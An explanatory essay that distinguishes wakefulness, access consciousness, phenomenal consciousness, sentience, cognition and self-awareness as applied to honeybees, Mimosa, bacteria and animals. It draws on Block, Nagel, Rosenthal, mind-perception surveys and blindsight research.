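# What "consciousness" means when applied to non-human organisms: thinking, learning, feeling and self-awareness

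## What can it mean to call an organism conscious?

People mean different things when they call a bee, a crab or a plant "conscious". Biologists, psychologists and philosophers use the word for being awake, noticing things, having information ready for use, having experiences and being aware of oneself. An organism might have some of these properties and lack others, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

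Two people can disagree about whether a honeybee is conscious without contradicting each other. One has read that bees learn which colours go with sugar water, and concludes that the bee is conscious. The other accepts all of those experiments but still says no, because nothing in them shows that the bee feels anything. Both could be right, because the first uses "conscious" to mean able to learn and the second uses it to mean able to feel.

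### The senses of the word

In the most common and least mysterious sense of the word, people and animals are conscious when they are awake and responsive, and unconscious when they are asleep, under anaesthetic or in a coma. The Open University's *Introducing consciousness* illustrates this sense with a line from Dickens about a man who wakes when his fever has gone "and consciousness returned". A plain name for it is wakefulness. It comes in degrees, as when an anaesthetic takes hold, and its boundaries are unclear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness* (2004) lists dreaming and hypnosis among the cases that are hard to classify.

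We also say that somebody is conscious *of* something, such as a face at the window. Philosophers call this transitive consciousness, because it takes an object. According to Rosenthal and Weisberg (2025), in *Concepts and definitions of consciousness*, we can be conscious of a thing either by sensing it or by having a thought about it as present. A person reading a page is conscious of the words but, as Berger points out in *Kinds of Consciousness*, not of the wall behind it. Being conscious of something in this sense requires little. In experiments on subliminal perception, people sincerely deny having seen a shape or a colour that nonetheless influences what they do. It seems that a person can register a thing without any experience of it, so some theorists doubt that transitive consciousness is a kind of consciousness at all.

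Access consciousness requires more than registering a stimulus. Ned Block, a philosopher who argued that the word "consciousness" conflates several concepts, coined the term in 1995 for information that is available for reasoning and for the rational control of action. In Berger's example, a dinner guest who hears a friend ask for the salt can think about what the friend wants, reply and reach for the salt. The person in the subliminal experiment, by contrast, cannot mention the shape or reason from it. Speech is the most convenient sign of access in humans, but the definition does not require it. How many animals have access consciousness therefore depends on how many of them reason and act rationally, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* notes.

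Phenomenal consciousness is having experiences of any kind, such as smelling lasagna or hearing a trombone. Each experience has its own character for the person who has it. The philosopher Thomas Nagel gave the standard formulation in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), where he held that a creature is conscious exactly when there is "something that it is like to be that organism". He explained in a footnote that he meant how things are for the subject, not what they resemble in human experience, although "what is it like?" usually asks for a comparison.

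Nagel wanted to know what it is like for a bat to be a bat, not how a human would feel in its place. A person can try to imagine having webbed arms and bad eyesight, catching insects by mouth at dusk and hanging upside down in an attic all day, but at best this shows what it would be like for a human to behave as a bat does. Nagel took it for granted that his question has an answer. He chose bats over wasps or flounders because the further an animal is from us on the evolutionary tree, the less people believe that it has any experience.

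An organism can have an experience without paying attention to it. The Open University course gives the example of a slight pain in the leg that had been there all day, mostly in the background. Turning one's attention to the pain is a further act, which philosophers call introspection, and the course suggests that dogs may have experiences without ever doing this. Philosophers disagree about whether phenomenal consciousness comes in degrees. *The Negative Semantic Argument* treats it as all or nothing, since it is definitely like something even to be half awake. The article *Phenomenal consciousness* allows that different species may have it to varying degrees.

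The word "sentience" is more ambiguous. Browning and Birch (2022), in *Animal sentience*, distinguish a broad sense from a narrow one. In the broad sense, sentience is the same thing as phenomenal consciousness. In the narrow sense, it is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pain, boredom, comfort or joy. This goodness or badness, called valence, is distinct from the rest of the experience. Pain, for example, usually combines a sensation of injury somewhere in the body with an unpleasantness, and the unpleasantness makes it bad. A person who looks at a grey wall and neither likes nor minds it has an experience with little or no valence. An organism whose experiences were all like that would be phenomenally conscious but not sentient in the narrow sense. Perhaps no such organism exists, but the definitions allow for one.

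Some authors use "sentience" in a much less demanding sense. In one sense listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consciousness, a sentient creature is one that can sense and respond to its world. *What the functions of consciousness are* objects to arguments that infer feelings from sentience in this sense. It criticizes a much-cited paper by Bjorn Merker, which used responsiveness to stimuli as its criterion and so, it argues, showed only that the animals were awake and responsive. *De-anthropomorphizing the mind* attributes a basic sentience to bacteria that avoid toxins and move toward nutrients. Its definition treats valenced responses and meaningful experiences as the same thing, which a sceptic would dispute. Since the wide sense already has its own name, it is clearest to keep "sentience" for the narrow one.

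Cognition is what the mind does with information, as when a driver remembers that a bridge is closed and works out another way home. Many researchers who compare species use Sara Shettleworth's definition of cognition as the set of mechanisms that let animals "acquire, process, store, and act on information". The definition mentions only animals, but nothing else in it requires a nervous system, and *Unification of Mind and Matter through Hierarchical Extension of Cognition*, which quotes it, also applies it to plants and single cells. *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution* notes that some authors use a stricter definition, under which cognition requires representations or computation, meaning roughly that something inside the organism has to stand for the things it deals with.

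Learning, which most accounts treat as part of cognition, is a lasting change in behaviour that comes from experience. "Experience" here means only that something happened to the organism, and leaves open whether the organism felt it. The change can be as slight as ceasing to notice a ticking clock (habituation), or it can involve picking up that one event predicts another or that an action brings a reward.

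Self-awareness, finally, is a family of capacities. They range from keeping track of which changes in sensory input an organism's own movements caused to having a story about its own life. Thinking "I should go to the store later" takes a fairly demanding kind of self-awareness because, as Berger observes, the thought is that the thinker in particular should go, not just that somebody should. Self-awareness and having experiences are closely related, but *A multidimensional approach to the self in non-human animals* warns against treating them as synonyms.

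### Conscious creatures and conscious states

So far, "conscious" has mostly described whole organisms, but it can also describe a single mental state, such as a perception, a desire or a fear. The philosopher David Rosenthal has argued for decades that these two uses need separating. In *Two Concepts of Consciousness*, Rosenthal (1986) wrote that we sometimes know what another person is thinking or feeling before that person does. For example, a colleague may notice that someone is angry when that person would honestly deny it. The anger is then a real mental state but not yet a conscious one. For Rosenthal, a conscious state is a mental state that one is conscious of being in. He thought we have no more reason to assume that all mental states are conscious than to assume that somebody sees every physical object.

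An awake animal might therefore have no conscious states. Rosenthal and Weisberg suggest that lizards and frogs could be awake, responsive and full of perceptions, but never conscious of anything in the way that a person consciously sees a tree. The Open University course raises the same doubt about a stunned fish that comes round, which plainly wakes up, though the author does not know whether it starts to have conscious experiences. A person can also have conscious states while asleep, as in a lucid dream, when she knows that she is dreaming.

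The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* reports that everyone in the field accepts some distinction between creature consciousness and mental-state consciousness. However, authors use these terms differently. Rosenthal uses "creature consciousness" to mean wakefulness. Sergent and de Vignemont (2026), in *Consciousness*, use it to mean being capable of consciousness at all, and they treat wakefulness, sleep and coma as different conditions that such a creature can be in. A sleeping dog therefore has creature consciousness in their sense but not in Rosenthal's.

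"Conscious state" also has more than one meaning. Rosenthal requires that the creature be aware of its state, while Nagel requires only that there be something it is like to have it. Nagel held that animals without language or thought have experiences but no beliefs about them. Anyone who asks whether a frog's perceptions are conscious has to say which meaning they intend.

### A honeybee and a Mimosa

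The honeybee and the sensitive plant, *Mimosa pudica*, illustrate the differences between these senses of "conscious". The honeybee has a brain of roughly a million neurons. The plant has no neurons, but folds its leaflets within seconds of a touch. The table lists what each sense of the word would require of them, and leaves open whether they meet those requirements.

| Sense | Honeybee | *Mimosa* |
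|---|---|---|
| Wakefulness | It alternates between a responsive condition and a sleep from which a stimulus can rouse it. | The same. Closing its leaves at night would not be enough unless the closed plant were also less responsive. |
| Being conscious of something | It detects a flower and responds to it. | It detects a touch and responds to it; a stricter reader will ask whether it perceives the touch. |
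| Access consciousness | What it has detected is available for choosing among several courses of action. | Information about a touch can guide more than one fixed reaction, in a way that deserves the name of reasoning or rational control. |
| Phenomenal consciousness | There is something it is like to be the bee. | There is something it is like to be the plant. |
| Sentience (narrow) | Some of its experiences feel good or bad, as sugar or an injury might. | Some of its experiences feel good or bad, as light or a torn leaf might. |
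| Cognition | It takes in, stores and uses information; on strict definitions it also represents its surroundings. | The same, without neurons. |
| Learning | Its behaviour changes lastingly because of what has happened to it, as when it returns to a colour that came with sugar. | Its behaviour changes lastingly because of what has happened to it, and fatigue or damage does not explain the change. |
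| Self-awareness | At the least, it separates the motion that its own flight produces in its visual field from motion in the world. | At the least, it separates the effects of its own movements from the effects of outside events. |

Rosenthal (2025) points out in *Dennett, nonhuman animals, and consciousness* that insects do sleep and wake, but that this sense of "conscious" (the first row) is not the one that concerns most people. They want to know whether any of the insect's mental states are conscious.

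Whether an organism has cognition can depend entirely on how cognition is defined. *Can Mimosa pudica Plants Enumerate Light Exposure Events?* cites a growing body of work in which plants meet the behavioural criteria that researchers normally use to identify cognition in animals that cannot speak. The paper argues that if plants do meet these criteria, cognition does not depend on neurons. A reader who thinks that cognition requires representations could accept every observation and still not call it cognition, because meeting behavioural criteria does not establish that a plant has representations.

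The entries for phenomenal consciousness are the same for the bee and the plant, and they include no behaviour. Phenomenal consciousness means that there is something it is like to be the organism, and nobody can observe this the way they can watch an organism sleep, choose or change its habits.

### How one property can be evidence for another

Behaviour and learning are not the same thing as experience, but observations of them can still be evidence of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on animals compares this to the relation between fever and influenza. A person can have either one without the other, yet fever is still evidence of influenza.

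Suppose, for example, that 10 people in a group of 100 have influenza. Of those 10, 8 have a fever; of the other 90, 9 do. Before taking anyone's temperature, a doctor should put the chance that a given person has influenza at 10 per cent. Of the 17 people with a fever, 8 have influenza, so for a person with a fever the chance rises to 8 in 17, or about 47 per cent. Fever is evidence of influenza here because it is eight times as common among people with influenza as among the rest, even though most people with a fever do not have influenza. If fever were equally common in both groups, finding that a person had one would not change the chance that they had influenza.

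The same could hold for access consciousness and phenomenal consciousness. The encyclopedia entry mentions that the link between them might be causal, so that having an experience helps to make information available for use, or constitutive, so that being available in the right way is part of what having an experience consists in. Either link would make access a marker of experience, meaning an observable trait that raises the probability of experience without proving it. Nagel left room for this. He allowed that anything complex enough to behave like a person might have experiences, and insisted only that no one could discover this by analysing the concept of experience. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* distinguishes the two kinds of consciousness and hypothesises that access consciousness builds on phenomenal consciousness. It proposes to infer phenomenal consciousness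 in other species from signs of access consciousness, an inference that is only as strong as the hypothesis.

Rosenthal thinks that inferences from behaviour fail at this step. Experiments on humans show that unconscious mental states can affect behaviour in much the same way as conscious ones, so when an animal behaves similarly, the state behind the behaviour may be unconscious. He suspects that such behaviour is about as common without consciousness as with it. This is a serious worry, but it has to be justified separately for each trait, because some kinds of behaviour might occur just as often without experience and others might not.

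The comparison is also limited because there is no separate test for experience in bees, whereas a doctor can test for the influenza virus and learn how often fever goes with it. The best evidence on how often a trait goes with experience comes from humans, who can report what they saw or felt. Researchers have to assume that the connection also holds in an animal with a very different brain, or in an organism with no brain.

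The two people arguing about the honeybee may still have a real disagreement. The first might accept that learning is not the same as feeling, but say that the bee's learning makes it more likely that it feels. The second might answer that this sort of learning is just as common in organisms that feel nothing. Experiments could bear on this dispute because it is about evidence.

### Which organisms, and what is it like?

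Researchers who study phenomenal consciousness in animals ask two questions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls the Distribution Question and the Phenomenological Question. The first is whether we can know which animals besides humans are conscious. The second is whether we can know what, if anything, their experiences are like. Both questions also make sense for plants and single cells, though fewer people expect these organisms to be conscious.

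In "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?", Nagel assumes that bats are conscious, which answers the Distribution Question for them, and asks what their experience is like. He thought we could answer this in part. From a bat's structure and behaviour, we can say that its sonar is a form of three-dimensional perception and that it feels some version of hunger and fear, but we can't grasp the specific character of those experiences.

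The encyclopedia entry argues that the privacy of experience supports at most a sceptical answer to the Phenomenological Question, though people sometimes take it to mean that science can tell us nothing about experience in animals. A sceptical answer to the Distribution Question requires the further premise that experience helps to explain no behaviour except speech. If experience does help to explain some other behaviour, then finding that behaviour in an animal can give us a reason to think the animal has experiences, even if no human will ever know what echolocation is like.

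Sentience in the narrow sense involves both questions. Whether a bee has any experiences is a question about the distribution of consciousness, while whether any of them hurt is a question about what they are like. A researcher could be confident that bees have experiences but have very little evidence about whether any of them hurt.

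## Is "consciousness" several concepts or one?

The senses of "conscious" might be separate concepts that share a word, or aspects of one thing. Arguments about animals and plants often depend on the answer, because many rely on evidence for one sense to support a conclusion about another.

### Block's argument for several concepts

Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, called consciousness a "mongrel concept", meaning that people treat several very different concepts as one and reason badly as a result. He compared this to a mistake by experimenters in seventeenth-century Florence, who had a single word, roughly "degree of heat", for what we now separate into temperature and heat. When they tested heat sources by whether they could melt paraffin, source A came out hotter than source B. When they tested by how much ice the sources could melt in a given time,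 B came out hotter.

A cup of water at 80°C will melt a flake of paraffin and a bathtub of water at 40°C won't, because the cup has a higher temperature. But the bathtub will melt far more ice, because it holds more heat. Someone with only one word for temperature and heat would have to say that the cup is hotter than the bathtub and also that the bathtub is hotter than the cup.

Block thought we are in a similar position with "conscious". He was willing to count four things as kinds of consciousness: experience, access, having and using a concept of oneself, and monitoring one's own mental states. He thought access was the one people most easily confuse with experience.

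Block's 1995 definition of access consciousness has three conditions. A state is access-conscious if being in it makes its content ready for use as a premise in reasoning, in the rational control of action and in the rational control of speech. The three together are sufficient, but Block made speech optional so that chimpanzees and other animals without language could qualify. The word "rational" excludes the guesses of people with blindsight, who can often guess correctly about things they deny seeing.

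Block soon changed the definition because, as Stoljar explains in *In Praise of Poise*, "ready for use" caused a problem. The philosopher Tyler Burge had described someone who is picturing a rainy night in Salisbury while his mind works on a philosophical problem in the background. He could call up the philosophical thoughts at any moment, so they are ready for use, but until he does, they do not seem to be conscious in any sense. Block's revised definition therefore required that the mind actually broadcast the information for use in reasoning and action. Stoljar thinks that Burge's example is a problem for the revised definition too, and proposes that the information must be ready for use because the subject is attending to something.

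Which animals have access consciousness depends on how demanding the definition is. In *Concepts of Consciousness*, a later version of the article, Block rejected David Chalmers's suggestion that access consciousness is direct availability for "global control". Even a slug has some machinery for controlling whatever resources it has, and Block did not want slugs to qualify so easily. He was looking for the kind of information processing that comes closest to matching experience. Yet in 1995 he had written that "very much lower animals" are access-conscious, without saying which ones. He also said that access comes in degrees and kinds and that no choice among them is right or wrong. Anyone who claims that a crab has access consciousness should therefore say how much access they mean.

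Block also argued that experience and access can each occur without the other, at least in principle. In one of his examples, you are deep in conversation and realise at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside for some time. In Block's view, you experienced the noise all along but had access to it only from noon. He also asked readers to imagine an animal whose brain damage has destroyed its capacity for reasoning and rational action but left its experiences intact. He did not know of any actual case of access without experience, and claimed only that it was conceivable.

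### How an argument slides from one sense to another

Block mainly objected to a way of arguing about what consciousness is for. The philosopher John Searle had drawn on the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield's descriptions of epileptic patients who kept walking, driving home or playing the piano during a seizure, but mechanically. Searle called these patients "totally unconscious" and concluded that consciousness gives us flexibility and creativity. Block replied that nobody had shown that the patients stopped having experiences. A patient who walks through a crowd presumably sees the people he avoids. He has plainly lost the ability to make new decisions, which is a matter of access. In another passage, Searle wrote that a driver who was totally unconscious of the road would crash, even though his epileptic driver got home. Block thought Searle meant experience when he wrote about the epileptic,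 and mainly access when he wrote about the crash.

The same thing can happen in an argument about an animal. Suppose that a bee can use what it has learned about a patch of flowers to choose among several routes, and that somebody argues:

1. The bee is conscious of where the flowers are, since it uses their location to decide what to do.
2. If an animal is conscious, there is something it is like to be that animal.
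3. Therefore, there is something it is like to be the bee.

No single meaning of "conscious" justifies both steps. If it means access-conscious in both, step 1 is plausible, but step 2 becomes the claim that every access-conscious animal has experiences, which may be true but needs evidence. If it means phenomenally conscious in both, step 2 is true by definition, but step 1 becomes the claim that the bee experiences the location of the flowers, and its choice of route has not shown that.

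Adding a premise that connects access to experience can repair this argument. Block said such a premise would be "a bold hypothesis, not a fallacy". The fallacy is failing to notice that the argument needs one. An argument that *Mimosa* has experiences can make the same mistake if it starts from the fact that the plant is "conscious of" a touch, in the sense of detecting it.

Confusing these concepts can also lead people to deny that an animal is conscious. Someone might reason that because dogs treat their reflection as a stranger, they are not self-conscious, therefore not conscious, and therefore not hurt by their injuries. Block granted for the sake of argument that dogs have no self-consciousness, but insisted that this gives us no reason to doubt that they feel pain.

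Consciousness researchers sometimes confuse different concepts too. Block found psychologists who introduced their subject as the feeling of a toothache or the experience of red, then offered a theory of how information becomes available for use. In *Paradox and cross purposes in recent work on consciousness* (2001), he identified three different concepts of consciousness in a single journal issue whose contributors thought their views were converging. The philosopher William Lycan accepts that there are several concepts. He begins *The Plurality of Consciousness* (2002) with "My topics are consciousness" and adds that the plural is deliberate.

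### Ambiguous, vague or a cluster

A word is ambiguous if it has more than one meaning, like "bank", and vague if it has one meaning with unclear borders, like "bald". There is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, and asking which meaning of "bald" the speaker has in mind does not help.

Ambiguity and vagueness have different remedies. If someone asks whether a snail is conscious and the word is ambiguous, we can ask which sense they mean. The answer may be yes in one sense and unknown in another. If the sense they choose is also vague, the question might still have no definite answer, because the snail might be a borderline case. Wakefulness is clearly vague. It is much harder to say whether experience is vague too, and the answer would affect theories of what experience is. Antony (2006), in *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness*, argues that if our concept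 of a conscious state is sharp, and correctly so, then common versions of several familiar theories are false, including the theory that conscious states are identical to physical states.

"Conscious" might also express a cluster concept, which groups features that usually occur together without requiring any particular one. Block's example is religion. A typical religion has supernatural beings, sacred objects, rituals, prayer and a moral code, but some forms of Buddhism have no supreme being and Quakers have no sacred objects. If "conscious" worked like this, a bee that was awake, learned quickly and had access to what it learned might count as conscious even if it felt nothing. That would be a strange result for someone who wanted to know whether the bee feels anything.

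Block considered the view that consciousness is a cluster concept, but concluded that the word is ambiguous. His test was whether people can confuse the things the word stands for, as they can with average and instantaneous speed. He admitted that the line between ambiguous words and cluster concepts could reasonably be drawn elsewhere. He also regarded access consciousness as itself a cluster concept, with speech as its least important feature. One can therefore believe that "conscious" is ambiguous, that one of its meanings is a cluster concept, and that another is vague.

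### The case for one concept

In a 2001 paper on whether "consciousness" is ambiguous, Michael Antony argued that the word is best treated as having one meaning in the literature on consciousness. *Why 'consciousness' means what it does* (2011) sets out this argument before disputing it. Antony accepted that "consciousness" has several meanings in everyday English, as in "class consciousness", but he thought these were harmless, just as geologists aren't confused by "rock" also meaning a kind of music. In his view, theorists of consciousness share one rich conception of a complicated phenomenon, which has qualitative features, causes and effects, and links to wakefulness, attention and reflection. They emphasise different features on different occasions, much as "good" means something different for a car and for a child without being ambiguous.

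In reply, the 2011 paper uses the history of the word to argue that its meanings are related but distinct. In the seventeenth century, "conscious" described people who knew something. Philosophers adopted "consciousness" for the special knowledge each of us has of our own mind. Late in the nineteenth century, psychologists began to say that people had mental states they could not know about directly, and the word came to distinguish conscious mental states from unconscious ones. The paper compares the word to "dental", which always has something to do with teeth but applies to a surgeon and to floss for different reasons.

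Related meanings are, if anything, more likely to cause confusion than unrelated ones. The Florentine experimenters, for example, confused heat with temperature. Antony also set wakefulness aside, arguing that theorists of consciousness are not trying to explain the sleep-wake cycle. This is less convincing for research on animals, where critics have accused Merker, for example, of treating evidence of wakefulness as evidence of experience.

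Antony made a better point in *Sidestepping the semantics of "consciousness"* (2004), which argues that people could confuse access with experience even if the word were not ambiguous, and that Block's argument is stronger without the claim about ambiguity. People confuse weather with climate, for example, even though the two have separate names. If access and experience are different properties, the argument about the bee has a gap whether or not "consciousness" is ambiguous.

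Some of Block's critics denied that phenomenal and access consciousness are different. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposes that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it globally available, in a "global workspace". In a commentary published with Block's article, he wrote that only evidence could show whether consciousness is one thing or several. Similarly, people used to think leukaemia and skin cancer had too little in common to be one kind of disease, until research on the genes that control cell growth suggested that all cancers involve the same underlying fault.

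Baars pointed out that if you fix your eyes on one letter on a page, you experience that letter and a few of its neighbours, and you can report, remember and act on them. You do not experience words further out and cannot do any of this with them, although your visual system processes them enough to aim your next eye movement. Baars added that evolution was unlikely to have produced two nearly identical organs, one useful and the other "merely personal".

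This is good evidence that experience and access go together when an adult human reads. It does not show that the two concepts are the same, just as the discovery about cancer did not make "leukaemia" another word for skin cancer. Block had allowed that experience and access might "amount to much the same thing empirically". Jennifer Church, another commentator, pointed out that if they are a single property, whatever is true of one is true of the other, as with water and H2O. The argument about the bee would then be sound, but its defender would have to establish that access and experience are one property in bees.

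The philosopher Daniel Dennett rejected Block's distinction and objected to how Block used evidence from blindsight. Block accepted the reports of people with blindsight that they experienced nothing in the blind area. But what people can report is the best sign of what they have access to, so Block was using a test for access as his only evidence about experience. Dennett concluded that the idea of experience independent of access is incoherent. He thought that mental states differ only in degree, in how rich their content is and how much influence they have. His conclusion seems too strong, because two properties can be different even if our tests cannot separate them. The evidence is still a problem, though, and more so for animals, which cannot report their experiences.

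Anthony Atkinson and Martin Davies took a position in between. They accepted that experience and access are two concepts, but suggested that experience explains access. For example, I can report my pain and act on it because I feel it. If they are right, we should expect some experiences without access, where the connection to reasoning is missing, but no access without experience. They were describing how humans are built, and bees might be built differently. If bees are built the same way, a bee with access also has experiences.

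### Two kinds of consciousness or two conditions for one

For Block, an animal with access but no experience would be conscious in one sense. Many people find this hard to accept. In the abstract of another 1995 commentary, listed on PhilArchive, Dan Lloyd objected that access alone does not make a state conscious in any sense. Block later replied that access can be a kind of consciousness even if it depends on experience, just as a parquet floor is a floor even though it needs another floor underneath.

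In *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025) agree that access and phenomenal consciousness are different concepts, but argue that Block was wrong to treat them as two types of consciousness. They propose instead that both are necessary conditions for a single consciousness. The organism must have information in a format that could be felt, and other systems within it must have access to that information. On their view, processing that fails either condition is unconscious, so an animal whose processing never meets both would not be conscious.

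Mudrik and colleagues hope this will help end a long dispute among neuroscientists. Sensory theories hold that certain kinds of processing in the brain's sensory areas are enough for experience, while cognitive theories hold that experience also requires processes elsewhere, often in frontal and parietal areas. Activity in the prefrontal cortex typically falls substantially when experimenters stop asking people to report what they see, which suggests that much of it was related to reporting. But in most of these studies, some prefrontal areas still track what the person sees. Mudrik and colleagues think each camp may have described half of the process, as happened with two rival theories of colour vision that turned out to describe successive stages.

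*In defense of a distinction* (Phillips, 2026) argues that Mudrik and colleagues' proposal only adds to the confusion. In terms of conditions, Block's claim is simply that a state could meet the condition for experience without meeting the one for access, or the reverse. According to Phillips, Mudrik and colleagues have replaced this with a different distinction, between what makes an experience feel one way rather than another and what makes it an experience at all. He calls the proposal "a partisan coup, not a negotiated peace", because he thinks whether experience can occur without access is a question of fact that nobody can answer "by conceptual fiat".

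The table shows how each view would describe two hypothetical animals.

| View | An animal with access but no experience | An animal with experience but no access |
|---|---|---|
| Block | It is access-conscious but not phenomenally conscious. | It is phenomenally conscious but not access-conscious. |
| Baars | There is no such animal, because access and experience are the same thing. | There is no such animal, for the same reason. |
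| Atkinson and Davies | We should not expect one if it is built as we are. | It could exist if the connection to reasoning were missing. |
| Mudrik and colleagues | It is not conscious. | The description is contradictory. Without access, the animal has at most information that could be felt. |
| Phillips | It meets one of Block's conditions, and whether it exists is an open question. | It meets the other condition, and whether it exists is equally open. |

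If an animal had access but no experience, Block would disagree with Mudrik and colleagues only about what to call it. Suppose a crab weighs the quality of a shelter against the danger of reaching it, but feels nothing. Both sides would agree about everything the crab can do and about its lack of feeling. Knowing that the crab is "conscious" by Block's definition would not tell us whether it can suffer.

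Mudrik and colleagues disagree with Block about whether there can be experience without access, and the disagreement is about more than words. Suppose a lizard is injured and also has brain damage that stops signals from the wound reaching whatever controls its decisions. On Block's view, the lizard may be in pain. Mudrik and colleagues hold that it is not, because the signals are only potentially painful until something in the lizard has access to them. Phillips seems right that we cannot settle by definition whether the lizard is in pain. Mudrik and colleagues have some evidence from the experiments on humans, but it bears on the lizard only if access plays the same role in lizards.

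The disagreement is smaller than it looks, however, because the two sides set different standards for access. Block requires that information be available for reasoning and rational action. For Mudrik and colleagues, even a minimal influence on thought or behaviour can be enough. Church had made a related point about the drill, that a person who has not yet noticed the noise may already be speaking louder because of it. By Block's standard that person lacks access to the noise, but by the looser standard they may well have it. Phillips notes that Block never claimed that experience could occur without any possible effect on behaviour. Many simple animals might meet only the looser standard, because what they detect affects their behaviour but plays no part in anything like reasoning. Both sides could accept that these animals have experiences.

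### How non-specialists sort mental capacities

Psychologists have studied how people with no stake in these theories divide up the mind. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) showed people pairs of characters and asked which was more capable of, for example, feeling pain. The study covered 18 mental capacities and surveyed 2,399 people online (Science News, *Two dimensions of mind perception*). The 13 characters included a frog, a family dog, a wild chimpanzee, an infant, a man in a persistent vegetative state and God (Harvard Gazette, *What does it mean to have a mind*, 2007).

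The answers varied along two dimensions, which the researchers called "experience" and "agency". Experience covered hunger, fear, pain and joy, while agency covered self-control, memory, planning and thought. These dimensions loosely resemble Block's distinction between experience and access. Self-awareness and having a personality went with experience, however, and morality went with agency.

Kara Weisman, Carol Dweck and Ellen Markman found three groups of capacities where Gray and colleagues had found two dimensions. They asked 1,400 American adults questions about different beings. In the first study, according to Stanford News (2017), half saw a picture of a beetle and half a picture of a robot, and they answered questions such as whether a beetle can experience joy. The researchers then looked at which answers went together. The "body" group included hunger and pain, the "heart" group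 included love, guilt and embarrassment, and the "mind" group consisted of perceptual and cognitive abilities such as remembering things.

HRI Scale Database's *Rethinking People's Conception of Mental Life* (2025) lists the survey items "being conscious" and "being self-aware" in the body group, along with hunger, pain and tiredness. Roughly, participants who thought a being could feel hunger and pain also tended to think it was conscious. This suggests that they associated consciousness with feeling more than with intelligence. But the group also includes free will and having intentions, so it is not purely about feelings.

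These studies show which capacities people expect to find together, not what their words mean. Most people expect an animal with a heart to have kidneys, but "heart" does not mean "kidney". The three groups seem fairly stable, at least in the United States, where Weisman, Dweck and Markman report that children sort capacities into them by age seven to nine. A later project, described in Inverse's *Sunday Scaries*, put similar questions to people at five field sites with different religious traditions. Weisman and colleagues reported in 2021 that adults and children at all five sites separated cognitive abilities from bodily sensations, but varied in where they placed emotions.

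In a 2010 paper, Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery asked whether non-philosophers have the concept of phenomenal consciousness. They described a simple robot and an ordinary student who behaved alike when picking out a red object or getting an electric shock. Non-philosophers tended to say that the robot saw red but did not feel pain, while philosophers tended to deny both. If the non-philosophers had been thinking about whether there was something it was like to be the robot, they should have given the same answer for both, since seeing red and feeling pain are standard examples of experience. Sytsma and Machery proposed that ordinary people connect experience closely with valence, or how pleasant or unpleasant a state is. Another possibility is that participants took "saw red" to mean only that the robot detected the colour. On either explanation, someone who says in a survey that a beetle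 sees a leaf but feels nothing has not said whether the beetle has visual experiences.

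## Can an organism think without feeling?

Anyone who says that a beetle sees a leaf but feels nothing assumes that perception can occur without experience. Perhaps thinking can too, but that depends partly on what counts as thinking, and researchers disagree widely about that.

### What counts as thinking

Shettleworth defines cognition in terms of the use of information, and includes perception, learning, memory and decision making. *The cognitive cell* (Lyon, 2015) extends this definition to microbes. A swimming bacterium senses how much sugar surrounds it, compares this with the level a few seconds earlier, and changes direction less often while the level is rising. It takes in information, stores it briefly and acts on it, so it meets the definition.

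*Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* defends such a "big tent". It argues that people who propose narrower definitions start from a feeling that some organisms, such as microbes and termites, can't be thinkers, and then look for a criterion that excludes them. For example, learning stopped counting as a mark of intelligence when researchers discovered that honeybees learn very fast.

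Adams and Garrison, in *The Mark of the Cognitive*, propose a much narrower definition, which ties cognition to actions that we explain by the organism's reasons. A woman who takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain has a reason for doing so, whereas a puff of air merely causes her to blink. Adams has since argued that plants and bacteria have no cognition because they respond only to the here and now, in a fixed way. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo, in *Are plants cognitive?*, dispute this for plants.

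On the wide definition, bacteria, plants and all animals think, so thinking without feeling is extremely common unless bacteria have experiences. On the narrow definition, bacteria do not think, and a bee thinks only if it acts on how it takes the world to be. Whether an organism can think without feeling is then harder to answer, because it is less obvious that anything could act for reasons without feeling anything.

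### Blindsight

The best-known evidence that information can guide behaviour without conscious experience comes from people with damage to the primary visual cortex, an area at the back of the brain that normal sight depends on. They report seeing nothing in part of their visual field. Yet if an experimenter makes them guess what is there, they often guess correctly, an ability called blindsight.

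GY, the most studied patient, lost almost all of this area in the left half of his brain after a traffic accident at age eight. Phillips, in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, quotes him as having lost "all the vision to my right", and as a boy he used to walk into lamp-posts. In the laboratory, however, GY could say which way something on his right was moving, in some conditions almost without error. Another patient, DB, could tell an X from an O.

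Tamietto, Orsenigo and Chittka write in *Bees, blindsight, and consciousness* that patients with blindsight can locate things, avoid obstacles and distinguish some wavelengths of light, but that these abilities tend to be inflexible. The patients have trouble combining information from the blind area with information from other senses, recognising a thing when its appearance changes, or applying what they have learned to a new situation. Blindsight is therefore a good example of cognition by Shettleworth's definition but a poor one by Adams and Garrison's. GY answers correctly when someone makes him answer, but as far as he can tell, he has no reason to choose one answer over the other.

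Phillips denies that blindsight is unconscious. He thinks the patients have weak, peculiar visual experiences and are too cautious to describe them as seeing. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such judgements, shows how this could happen. It assumes that a stimulus produces an internal signal whose strength varies from trial to trial, and that some random activity, or noise, occurs even without a stimulus. A person's sensitivity, *d*′, is the distance between the average signal and the average noise, measured in standard deviations. The person says "yes, I saw something" only when the signal is stronger than some threshold, and *c* is the height of that threshold above the midpoint between the two averages.

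Suppose that *d*′ and *c* are both 2. The threshold is then one standard deviation above the average signal from a stimulus, so the person says "yes" on only about 16 per cent of the trials that include one. Now suppose that the experimenter shows two intervals, one of them with a stimulus, and asks which it was. The person can pick the interval with the stronger signal, so the threshold no longer matters. The proportion of correct answers is Φ(*d*′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is about 92 per cent, even though the same person usually denies seeing anything when asked yes or no. Phillips cites measurements by Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey, who found that GY's *c* was about 2 when he answered yes or no, and about 0 when he chose between two intervals.

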